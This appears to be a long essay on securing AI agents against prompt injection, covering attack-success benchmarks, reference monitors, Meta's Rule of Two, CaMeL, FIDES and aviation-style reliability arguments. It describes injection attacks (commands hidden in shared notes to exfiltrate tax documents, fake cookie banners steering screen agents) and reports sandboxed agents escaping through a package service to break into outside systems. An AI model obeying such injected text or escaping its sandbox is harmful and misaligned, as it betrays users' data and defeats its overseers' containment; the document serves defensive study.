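The Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic now uses allows a comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It has 28 scenarios in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as stolen or destroyed data or an unwanted payment. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. It tested Claude without additional safeguards, but tested rival models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards.

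Opus 5 did best. An attacker succeeded against it 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The best model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.5 at 20.8%, despite all the training against GPT-Red between the two.

Some of OpenAI's own results look better. Its system card reports that Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. Sol scored 0.910 on a harder set of attacks through search and other tools, where GPT-5.1 had scored 0.423. OpenAI added results against GPT-Red in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, about 75 times the rate for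 direct attacks.

OpenAI's 3.77% is for single attempts, while Anthropic's 20.0% allows 15 attempts. With one attempt, Sol failed 3.1% of the time in Anthropic's test, which is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two tests used different attacks.

A company choosing among the three GPT-5.6 models on security grounds would get opposite answers from the two tests. Against GPT-Red, the smaller, cheaper Terra and Luna did slightly better than Sol, with attack success rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. In Anthropic's comparison they did much worse than Sol, with rates of 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. Training against GPT-Red may have taught all three models to resist its style of attack, while resisting the Gray Swan attacks, which came from a public competition, took a more general skill that only the larger Sol had learned to any extent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are consistent with this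 explanation but don't establish it.

Even one company's scores for the same model can change between reports. VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for connectors in that model's report and 1.000 in the later GPT-5.6 report. OpenAI warns that it takes comparison values from recent versions of its older models, which may explain the change. VentureBeat also found in spring 2026 that Google claimed better resistance for Gemini 3 without publishing a rate, and that the industry had no common standard for measuring resistance. Gray Swan's tests may be becoming one, since *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the newer company Reflection, also includes them.

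OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol.

 

### How far the comparison with fraud goes

The best argument for the developers' view doesn't depend on any particular benchmark. Firms have always relied on people who can be fooled. They limit their losses by requiring two signatures on large payments and capping what one clerk can spend, and they insure against the losses that remain. Nobody demands proof that a new bookkeeper can't be deceived. If an agent falls for tricks no more often than a careful employee, it seems odd to hold it to a stricter standard.

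The comparison with employees is weaker on accountability. An employee who sends tax documents to a stranger may lose his job, and knowing this makes him hesitate over an odd request. An agent faces no such consequence, although training with rewards and penalties can produce similar caution in advance. After a loss, only the people and companies around the agent can be held responsible.

Employees also differ from one another, so a swindler who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, and he has no duplicate of the clerk to practise on. Copies of a model are identical, which lets an attacker rehearse on the model he means to attack, as GPT-Red practised on a simulated Vendy. Anthropic itself points out that one hostile text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose victims.

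In terms of the formula, identical copies make N large. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack costs $50,000 to devise and almost nothing to use, and that each success brings in $100. At Sol's 3.1% per attempt, the attacker recovers his costs after about 16,000 uses. At the 0.2% for Opus 5 he needs about 250,000. The lower rate gives the developer far more time to react, but a popular web page could reach either number. (A real attacker would also use his best attack, which probably works more often than the average one in a test.)

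Having identical copies of an agent also helps defenders. OpenAI could send its repaired browser agent to every Atlas user, whereas no employer can retrain every clerk overnight. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's blog, pointed out that an attack on a model keeps working until someone changes the model, and that training large models is very expensive. In the meantime, developers can update a classifier or a rule in the system message. Much therefore depends on how quickly they find attacks that outsiders are already using. OpenAI calls its repair process rapid but gives no times for it.

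Responding quickly to attacks doesn't help with every kind of loss. A bank can often refund a fraudulent card payment, so the developers' approach suits a shopping agent with a low spending limit. But nobody can recall tax documents once a stranger has them, so even rare successful attacks may be unacceptable for an agent with access to such documents.

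## The view that security must come from outside the model

If an agent must never send tax documents to a stranger, its developer can put a program between the model and the mail server to block such emails. The model may still follow a hidden command and request the email, but it won't be sent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a general case for this approach. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs.

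When a program on a laptop needs a file, it has to request it from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks whether the program has permission. The result of that check is the same whether the program is working properly, faulty or under a hacker's control. An agent built this way would block a forbidden action whether the model requested it because of an injection, a misunderstanding or a goal of its own. By the paper's definition, a forbidden action that the software blocks in time is not a breach, even if the attacker completely fooled the model.

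The argument against relying on training for security draws on the history of image-recognition models. Researchers tried for years to make these models resist doctored pictures, and attackers repeatedly got past their defences. The paper argues that language models show the same pattern and that attackers haven't had to work much harder to keep succeeding. (That last claim is hard to reconcile with the falling success rates of attacks on Opus 5, although those come from Anthropic's own tests.) The paper says developers should keep training their models, since a model that resists most injections leaves less for the rest of the system to catch, but that security shouldn't depend on the model alone.

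### The reference monitor

One design puts a boundary between the model and everything worth protecting. The model's side contains its context window, most of its tools and whatever those tools return. The other side contains the user's files and mail account, the network and the agent's stored memories. The model can reach these only by making a request. A component called the reference monitor compares each request with a written policy and either passes it on or rejects it. Responses come back through the monitor, which can hold back anything the model shouldn't see.

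The checkpoint may be several programs, such as one that guards network traffic and another that guards the tools, as long as together they cover every route. These programs, the policy, the operating system and the sandbox (a sealed-off area where the agent's code runs) make up the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for security to hold. The model isn't one of those parts. Each program in the checkpoint can be small and written for one purpose, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. The user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive.

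A reference monitor's policy has to change with the task, so someone or something has to keep writing new policies. A policy that allowed the agent to read mail but change nothing could have stopped the agent that hid a deadline by marking a message as read. But the next day the same user may ask the agent to mark her newsletters as read, which that policy would block.

### Five principles from older systems

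The paper takes five principles from decades of work on operating systems and networks and applies them to agents.

Least privilege gives each component only the permissions its task needs. Android, for example, keeps an app out of other apps' files. An agent that summarises mail would get permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything.

The trusted computing base must also resist tampering, or an attacker can rewrite the rules. Computers have hardware that checks at start-up whether the operating system is genuine. In an agent, the weak spot may be something that doesn't look security-related, such as a settings file or the notes the agent keeps about its user between sessions. If text from a web page can get into those notes, the agent may treat it as the user's wishes from then on.

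Complete mediation means that every request goes through the monitor, including requests that look harmless. A developer might block email to strangers but forget that data can also leave through image addresses.

Those rules cover access, but secure information flow concerns what happens to data once the agent has it. Permission to read tax documents and permission to send email may each be reasonable, but the theft comes from using both on the same data. The system therefore has to track where data came from and stop it from reaching the wrong place, even indirectly. All eleven real attacks that the paper analyses involve a lapse of this kind.

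The last principle is that a design should still work when people make mistakes. Users approve requests they don't understand, administrators write policies that are too permissive, and developers leave bugs in the monitor.

### The Rule of Two

A developer can apply some of this without tracking any data, by limiting what an agent may combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) resembles the lethal trifecta but defines two of its three conditions more broadly. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision may have no more than two of these properties:

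- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" takes in bookings, payments and deletions, which the trifecta leaves out.

Meta's main example is an email agent that reads a spam message containing a command to collect and forward private mail. The developer can block the attack with any one of three restrictions. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment that holds no private data, or send mail either only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. The rule also lets an agent swap one property for another during a session. For example, it might browse the open web first, then lose all outside communication before it gets access to internal systems.

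Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers more than theft, but took back part of that praise in an update to the post. Meta's diagram marks as safe an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things but has no access to private data, and he pointed out that such an agent can still do harm. One of Meta's own examples is an agent of this kind, a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms. A hostile page might get it to submit hundreds of false complaints without touching anything private.

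Meta could answer that any system worth protecting from false complaints is sensitive, which would put the assistant over the limit. But "sensitive" would then cover nearly everything an attacker might want to damage, and the rule would give developers much less guidance.

Other pairs have problems too. An agent that can't send or change anything can still mislead its user, and Meta counts false answers among the less serious outcomes that its rule doesn't address. An agent that reads mail only from trusted senders can still be attacked if someone breaks into a trusted sender's account. The rule is a good way to spot the most dangerous designs quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent is secure, and Meta doesn't claim that it does.

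### Six design patterns

The Rule of Two doesn't tell a developer how to build the agent, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) offer specific designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they ask what useful agents people can build if each is limited to certain tasks. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs meant to meet this requirement.

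| Pattern | How it limits the agent | A use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A shop's chatbot fetches a link to the customer's last order |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | An assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a narrow answer, such as yes or no | An assistant picks out this month's invoices from a folder of files |
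| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans the work, and a model without tools reads the untrusted text | An assistant writes to an address that appears in a letter |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | An assistant reads the schedule, has another model format it, and emails it |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | A customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a discount |

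The patterns differ considerably in how much protection they give. An action selector is immune to injections in the data its tools handle, because the model never reads that data, but it can take only the actions its developer planned in advance. With map-reduce, an injection in a file can make the agent wrongly count that file as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

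Plan-then-execute gives an attacker more options. A command hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the contents of the email to the boss. Steps that seem harmless can also do damage together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

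In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which uses a planning model and a separate model without tools. When the model without tools finds an address in a letter, ordinary software stores the address under a name such as `$VAR`. The planning model can ask to send a message to `$VAR`, but it never sees the address. The software fills in the address only when it sends the message, so no text from the letter can influence the planner. Several later systems use the same technique.

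### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which puts the code-then-execute pattern into practice and adds a policy check. Willison complained of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection over the previous two and a half years, but wrote that CaMeL finally made some.

Suppose a user says, "Send the draft contract to the address in the notes from Tuesday's meeting." The notes are a shared document that several people can edit, and an attacker has added a command to find the user's tax documents and send them to him. An ordinary agent would read the notes while it had access to its search and email tools, and the user would have to rely on the model's training to make it ignore the command.

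CaMeL divides the work among two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions one at a time. The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and the tool descriptions but none of the notes. From these it writes a program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
notes    = find_file("notes from Tuesday's meeting")
address  = ask_reader("Where should the contract go?", notes)
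contract = find_file("draft contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

The planner does nothing further. The interpreter runs the program. At the line with `ask_reader`, it gives the notes to the other model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return text. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks those records against a policy before each tool call.

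The command to steal the tax documents fails. The reader may well follow it, but the reader has no tools, and no line of the program searches for tax documents. The attacker can't add such a line, however he words his command, because the planner finished the program before the notes were opened. In this respect, CaMeL protects an agent in roughly the way a parameterised query protects a database.

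A cleverer attacker would tamper with the address instead of the program. The table below compares that attack with a run without tampering, under a policy that allows a document to be sent only to people who already have permission to read it.

| Step | Honest notes | Notes with a command to give the attacker's address |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | The interpreter records that several people can edit them | The interpreter records the same |
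| Ask the reader for the address | The reader returns Anna's address, and the interpreter records that it came from the notes | The reader returns the attacker's address, and the interpreter records that it came from the notes |
| Find the contract | The interpreter records who may read it, including Anna | The interpreter records the same list |
| Send the email | Anna may read the contract, so the email goes out | The attacker may not read it, so the interpreter blocks the email |

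Without the policy, the interpreter would run all four lines exactly as the planner wrote them and send the contract to the attacker.

The policy also blocks the legitimate email if Anna is a new client who has never had access to the contract. The interpreter can't tell her address from a thief's, because both came from the same shared document. The system could ask the user to confirm the address, which is at least a more specific question than most approval requests.

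### What a fixed program leaves open

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that the contract example combines. Control flow integrity, which designs like CaMeL guarantee, means that the planner alone determines which tool calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted text can't corrupt the values passed to those calls or determine the choice between them. Dividing the work between two models doesn't provide data flow security, so policies have to.

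The guarantee also doesn't help when the planner's instructions come from untrusted text. If the user says "do what Anna asks in her message", the planner can't write the program without reading the message. If the user copies hostile text from a website into a request, the planner treats that text as the user's own instructions.

CaMeL has worked well on AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated office, travel, banking and chat accounts. AgentDojo's tools, such as `send_email`, have clear names and inputs, and the planner can foresee most of what will happen. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged about 52 lines, with five tool calls and four branches (points where the program can take different paths).

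They then adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner still can't see the screen, so it must write a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner, a login page or a browser that is already open. The average program grew to 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of the steps in a plan were fallbacks that didn't run. When the program runs, a vision model describes the screen, another isolated model answers a yes-or-no question about that description, and the interpreter picks the branch. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models reach without this protection.

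An attacker can't add a branch to the program, but he can influence which one the interpreter takes. Foerster and colleagues call this Branch Steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a picture of a cookie banner. The program has a step for dismissing cookie banners, since almost every website has one, so the agent clicks on the fake and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the program.

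A policy helps much less with agents that work through a screen than it did with the contract. A rule about `send_email` can refer to recipients and attachments, but a click at a given point on the screen might log in, delete a file or accept cookies, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues therefore considered two further checks, one that compares the screenshot with the page's underlying code and another that uses an independent model to judge whether the click makes sense. They also devised an attack that exploits each check's weakness, and they expect any such defence to be probabilistic. The security of these agents therefore still depends partly on models that are usually, but not always, right.

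### FIDES and labels on data

Information flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and blocks actions that would send it where it isn't allowed to go. CaMeL's records are a form of this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system designed around these labels.

Each piece of data carries a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it, and an integrity label, which can list the people who could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces of data x and y, the labels combine as well:

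readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Carl are allowed to read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora are allowed to read another, only Ben and Carl are allowed to read a summary of both. If the same lists describe who could have written the documents, any of the four could have influenced the summary. So as a summary draws on more documents, fewer people are allowed to read it and more people could have influenced it.

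Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce two policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, goes ahead only if everything that shaped the call has a trusted label. And data may go to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(data)

so that everyone who receives it has permission to read it. This second policy doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent, but it limits what the attacker can get.

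Applied simply, these rules would soon stop an agent from acting, because the first email from a stranger would give its whole context window an untrusted label. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context by storing it under a name, as the dual LLM pattern does. Unlike that pattern, it hides only text that would lower the context's trust level, so the planner can still read everything else. FIDES also chooses actions one at a time, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance.

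Suppose a user asks an agent to send her manager a summary of her last three emails. FIDES fetches the emails and stores them where the planner can't read them. A separate model without tools summarises them, and FIDES stores the summary in the same way. The planner then sends the stored summary to the manager. The user named the manager, and no text from the emails influenced the decision to send. But a hostile email can still corrupt the summary or leave it blank, because the model that writes the summary reads the email.

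Costa and colleagues suggest this division for messages, requiring a trusted source for the recipient but not for the content. Under that rule, the request to send a contract to the address in the meeting notes would fail even without an attacker, because other people can edit the notes. The policy in the CaMeL example allowed Anna's address. Both policies are defensible, and the choice between them depends on how a particular office works.

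Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text. If a user wants a calendar entry for each meeting requested by email, the planner has to know whether an email contains a request. FIDES can have the isolated model answer that question and accept only "yes" or "no". An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold a set of instructions. The attacker can still make the answer wrong and put a false meeting in the calendar.

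#### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacker planted commands knowing which tools the agent had. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. A much simpler defence, in which the model discards unnecessary tools at the start, allowed 20. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent.

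So the checks provided the security, and hiding text from the planner mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than the basic agent under the same policies.

The count of zero successful attacks depends on some favourable choices. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers rejected after checking each by hand. They excluded cases from across all the designs they tested, including actions that their policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link, and attacks that changed a text but none of the agent's actions. They had also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields where AgentDojo plants its attacks. A company would have to label its own data without knowing where the next attack will come from. If it marks a field containing an attack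 as trusted, the checks will let the attack through every time.

An agent can also follow the policy and still make a poor decision. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if a suspicious transaction had come in. The agent looked at amounts and dates, which were labeled as trusted. It mistook a large payment for a suspicious one and changed the password without reading what the payment was for.

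#### Leaks and labels that spread

FIDES blocks the direct copying of private data to places where outsiders can see it, but it doesn't block everything they could infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent opens a booking service only after reading certain kinds of email, the service's operator may learn something about the email even though none of its text was sent. Costa and colleagues knowingly accept this gap. To close it, they would have to forbid nearly all visible actions after the agent has read anything private.

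Labels also tend to spread. A language model mixes everything in its context window, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. After a long task, every value may carry the label "could have come from anyone", and then the labels no longer distinguish one value from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and suggests measuring how much each input affected the output, for instance by removing an email and seeing whether the agent's next action changes. Such measurements would give the agent more freedom, but they are estimates, and an attacker could look for cases where they are wrong.

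### Who writes the policy

Android can work with fixed permissions because an app does a known set of jobs. Its developer picks the permissions, and the user sees them when she installs it. An agent gets a new job with every request, in ordinary English, and the job may change along the way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore wants software that translates such requests into formal policies and can show that the translation is correct. If N is the request in English and P is the formal policy, the ideal is that for every action a and every situation s the agent could reach,

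N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s

A program can evaluate the right-hand side, but nobody can reliably evaluate the left, because people disagree about what "don't share anything sensitive" forbids. Even a clear rule may be hard to enforce, since it refers to something like merger plans while the monitor receives a command to copy a file. The paper concedes that any automatic comparison of N and P will be probabilistic and lists the translation among the field's unsolved problems.

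For now, developers mostly use a language model for the translating. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes an architecture in which a component called the orchestrator turns each task into a plan and a policy. If the orchestrator relies on a language model, the untrusted component is writing the rules. This is less of a problem if the model works only from the user's request, as CaMeL's planner does, because no outsider has had a chance to steer it, though it may still misinterpret the request.

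That protection disappears when the policy has to change mid-task, because a model that revises the rules after reading a web page is open to injection again. A second model that judges each action in place of fixed rules is also open to injection, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects such a model as a reference monitor.

If a developer removes actions from a written policy's permitted set and changes nothing else, everything the old policy excluded stays excluded. Training doesn't guarantee this, as Opus 4.8's setback in coding showed. People can also read and analyse a policy before anyone attacks the system, although this helps only if the monitor covers every route.

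### Agents that look for gaps

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. The sandboxes blocked direct connections to the internet, but all of them could use a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents used this service to exchange messages and send requests to the outside world, a route that OpenAI had missed. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

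Critics conclude that a sufficiently capable model will escape any enclosure, but the paper argues that this enclosure broke the principles. The package service could make requests that no monitor checked, it gave the agents wider network access than their task needed, and it let data pass between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate. This diagnosis seems right, but it was made after the event, and OpenAI's engineers presumably knew the principles too. The paper acknowledges that complete mediation is hard when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. Its case is stronger for a mail agent with six tools than for an agent that can write and run any program.

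### Proving that an injection adds nothing

For a small enough system, researchers can try to prove that no gap exists. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a definition for this purpose and makes it precise enough for a computer to check the proof. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one, the reference agent, which has the same plan and the same monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. For any two values u and v that the user's private data might take, the agent is secure if

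attacker can tell u from v using the real agent ⇒ attacker can tell u from v using the reference agent

If an agent meets this definition, prompt injection gives the attacker no information he couldn't have had anyway. The definition covers everything the worst possible model could do within the stated assumptions, so the result doesn't depend on which attacks someone thought to try. The result still depends on the plan and the policy. If a user tells her agent to publish her calendar on a public web page, the agent can do so and still meet the definition, because the reference agent would publish it too.

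## The view that AI should meet the proof demanded of aircraft

An aircraft maker has to persuade a regulator that a new airliner's design is safe before the airliner enters service. Companies put AI agents on sale first, then train the next version to resist the attacks that researchers and criminals find. The most demanding view of agent security is that if many people will depend on an agent, the company should have to show that it is safe before releasing it.

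Littlewood and Strigini (1993), two specialists in software reliability, argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a project states its other risks in numbers, it is unreasonable to exempt the software. Someone should have to demonstrate rigorously that the software meets its target. They had aircraft, trains and reactors in mind, but it seems reasonable to include an agent with access to the mail and money of millions of people. Most of the paper, however, explains why nobody could give such a demonstration for complex software.

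### Where one in a billion comes from

In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how a maker can show that an airliner's systems are safe. The maker works out what could go wrong with each function, grades each failure by its effects, and shows that the failure is rare enough for its grade.

| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
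|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Aircraft rules set no limit on the probability of failures that don't affect safety, such as a dead seatback screen. The maker only has to show that the entertainment system can't interfere with anything important.

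The figure of one in a billion goes back to the Concorde programme of the 1960s, and the reasoning behind it was rough. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that those systems had at most a hundred ways of causing a catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally:

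10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The figure therefore applies to one kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA adds that the figure isn't a goal for the accident rate, and that a calculation alone doesn't show that a design complies.

Factories, refineries and railways have a similar scale. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each system a safety integrity level (SIL). According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, a SIL 1 system that works continuously may fail dangerously between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ times an hour. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. An emergency shut-down system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, is rated instead by the chance that it fails when needed, which at SIL 4 must be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

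The aviation standard for software, DO-178C, sets the amount of work developers must do according to the damage a fault could cause, from level E, where the software can't affect safety, to level A, where a fault could be catastrophic. It doesn't require them to show a failure rate. At level A, developers must trace every requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to the requirements. Someone other than the programmer must do many of the checks. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if the code allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the speed is below a limit, one pair of tests must differ only in whether the wheels are on the ground, and another only in whether the speed is below the limit.

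A language model could pass that last check without anyone learning whether it is safe. The program that runs the model is fairly short and consists mostly of multiplication, so a few prompts might exercise every decision in it. But how the model handles a stranger's email depends on billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement such as "ignore commands in email".

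### Why testing can't show it

Suppose a maker simply ran a system and waited. If the system fails with probability p in any hour, and one hour doesn't affect the next, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker wants to rule out every value of p that would probably have caused a failure by now. With the usual 95% confidence, the largest value still possible satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

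n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It gave the earlier estimate that 6,000 failed attempts on an AI assistant are compatible with a success rate of one in 2,000. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, n has to be three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, and any failure during the test would make it longer.

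Running many copies at once shortens testing, but it can still take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies tested together, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

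Littlewood and Strigini asked instead what a person with no prior opinion should believe about a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer is that the chance of its running for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Anyone who wants to be more confident needs a reason other than the test.

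Developers usually repair faults as they find them, so the system should improve as testing goes on. Butler and Finelli examined this improvement using data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that rate of improvement continued, the program would reach their target after 23 repairs, but the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing reveals common faults early, leaving rare ones that take far longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

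OpenAI's cycle of finding attacks and retraining is a form of the same process. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so confidence in a repaired program has to come from another long run without failures. Retraining adds a further difficulty, because it can change a model's behaviour far from the fault that prompted it. A good record for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next. Opus 4.8, for example, did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding test.

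Agents have one advantage over aircraft in that a developer can copy them at almost no cost. A million copies would complete three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible for ordinary software, but that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the program that marks the results are trustworthy. With agents, somebody would have to decide whether each summary and booking from billions of hours of work was right. People couldn't check that many, and a second model that missed one bad summary in a thousand couldn't support a claim of one in a billion.

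### How aviation manages without the test

Airliners are very safe, even though nobody tests one for 340,000 years. Much of that safety comes from a design rule that sets no numerical target. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to design the aircraft so that the failure isn't catastrophic.

The rule also makes the arithmetic manageable. If a catastrophe requires two parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails independently once in 100,000 hours, the combined probability is

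10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is better than the target. By the rule of three, showing a rate of 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 hours, and 35 copies can run that long in a year.

A designer who applied the same rule to an agent would assume that an attacker fools the model on every task, whatever it scored in tests, and ask what else would keep the attacker from the tax documents. This is very close to David C's advice and to the case for a reference monitor. The aircraft comparison therefore supports security outside the model more than it supports requiring any particular failure rate of the model itself.

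Designers can also keep the critical parts simple. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can analyse a life-critical system only if they design it for analysis, with few interacting parts that fail in simple ways. Littlewood and Strigini add that designers can change as little as possible from one version to the next, so that experience with the old version still counts. A monitor that checks recipients against a list could be simple and change little between versions, but a frontier model is enormous and its developer replaces it every few months.

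The crew is a safeguard too, but the FAA doesn't let an aircraft maker rely on pilots to make up for a poor design. If the safety argument depends on the crew responding to a failure, the maker has to consider whether they will notice it, understand it and have time to act. Few agent companies could show that the person who clicks "approve" will notice a harmful action, understand it and have time to stop it.

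When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates and publishes the probable cause. The FAA can then order every operator of that aircraft type to make a repair. A fault that centuries of testing would have missed may therefore cause only one accident. Agent companies can repair every copy even faster, but investigators may never learn of a prompt injection that leaves no obvious damage.

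Regulators also accept evidence about how a company works. DO-178C consists largely of this, and so do the parts of IEC 61508 that deal with software. It is weaker than it looks. Suppose a method of development has produced n systems, all of them good enough. Starting from no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will also be good enough at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten systems out of ten have succeeded, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh will fall short. A 2011 assessment called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what following its recommended practices shows about a system's reliability. The standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate the highest levels.

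Bridge builders also make a bridge stronger than the expected load requires, a practice The Economist recommended for AI. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that such safety margins depend on continuity. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will hold thirty, whereas a program that handles a long, complicated message may fail on a short, simple one. Nobody knows what it would mean to build a language model to withstand twice the deceit it is expected to face. A designer can still leave a margin in what the agent is allowed to do, for instance by capping its spending well below what its owner can afford to lose.

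### Copies that fail together

The calculation with two parts works only if the parts fail independently. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables two parts at once. The FAA's list of such causes includes a burst pressure vessel, a leak, a local fire, a lost power supply and a mistake in the original requirements.

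A hardware maker can put the two parts in separate boxes on separate power supplies. The natural equivalent in software is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculated how often two of three versions would be wrong together if each ran once a second and gave a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, this happens about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance of a joint failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

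John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption. They had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give the reason that some inputs are simply harder than others, so programmers who have never met tend to get the same ones wrong. If θ(x) is the chance that a newly written version fails on input x, then for two versions

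P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

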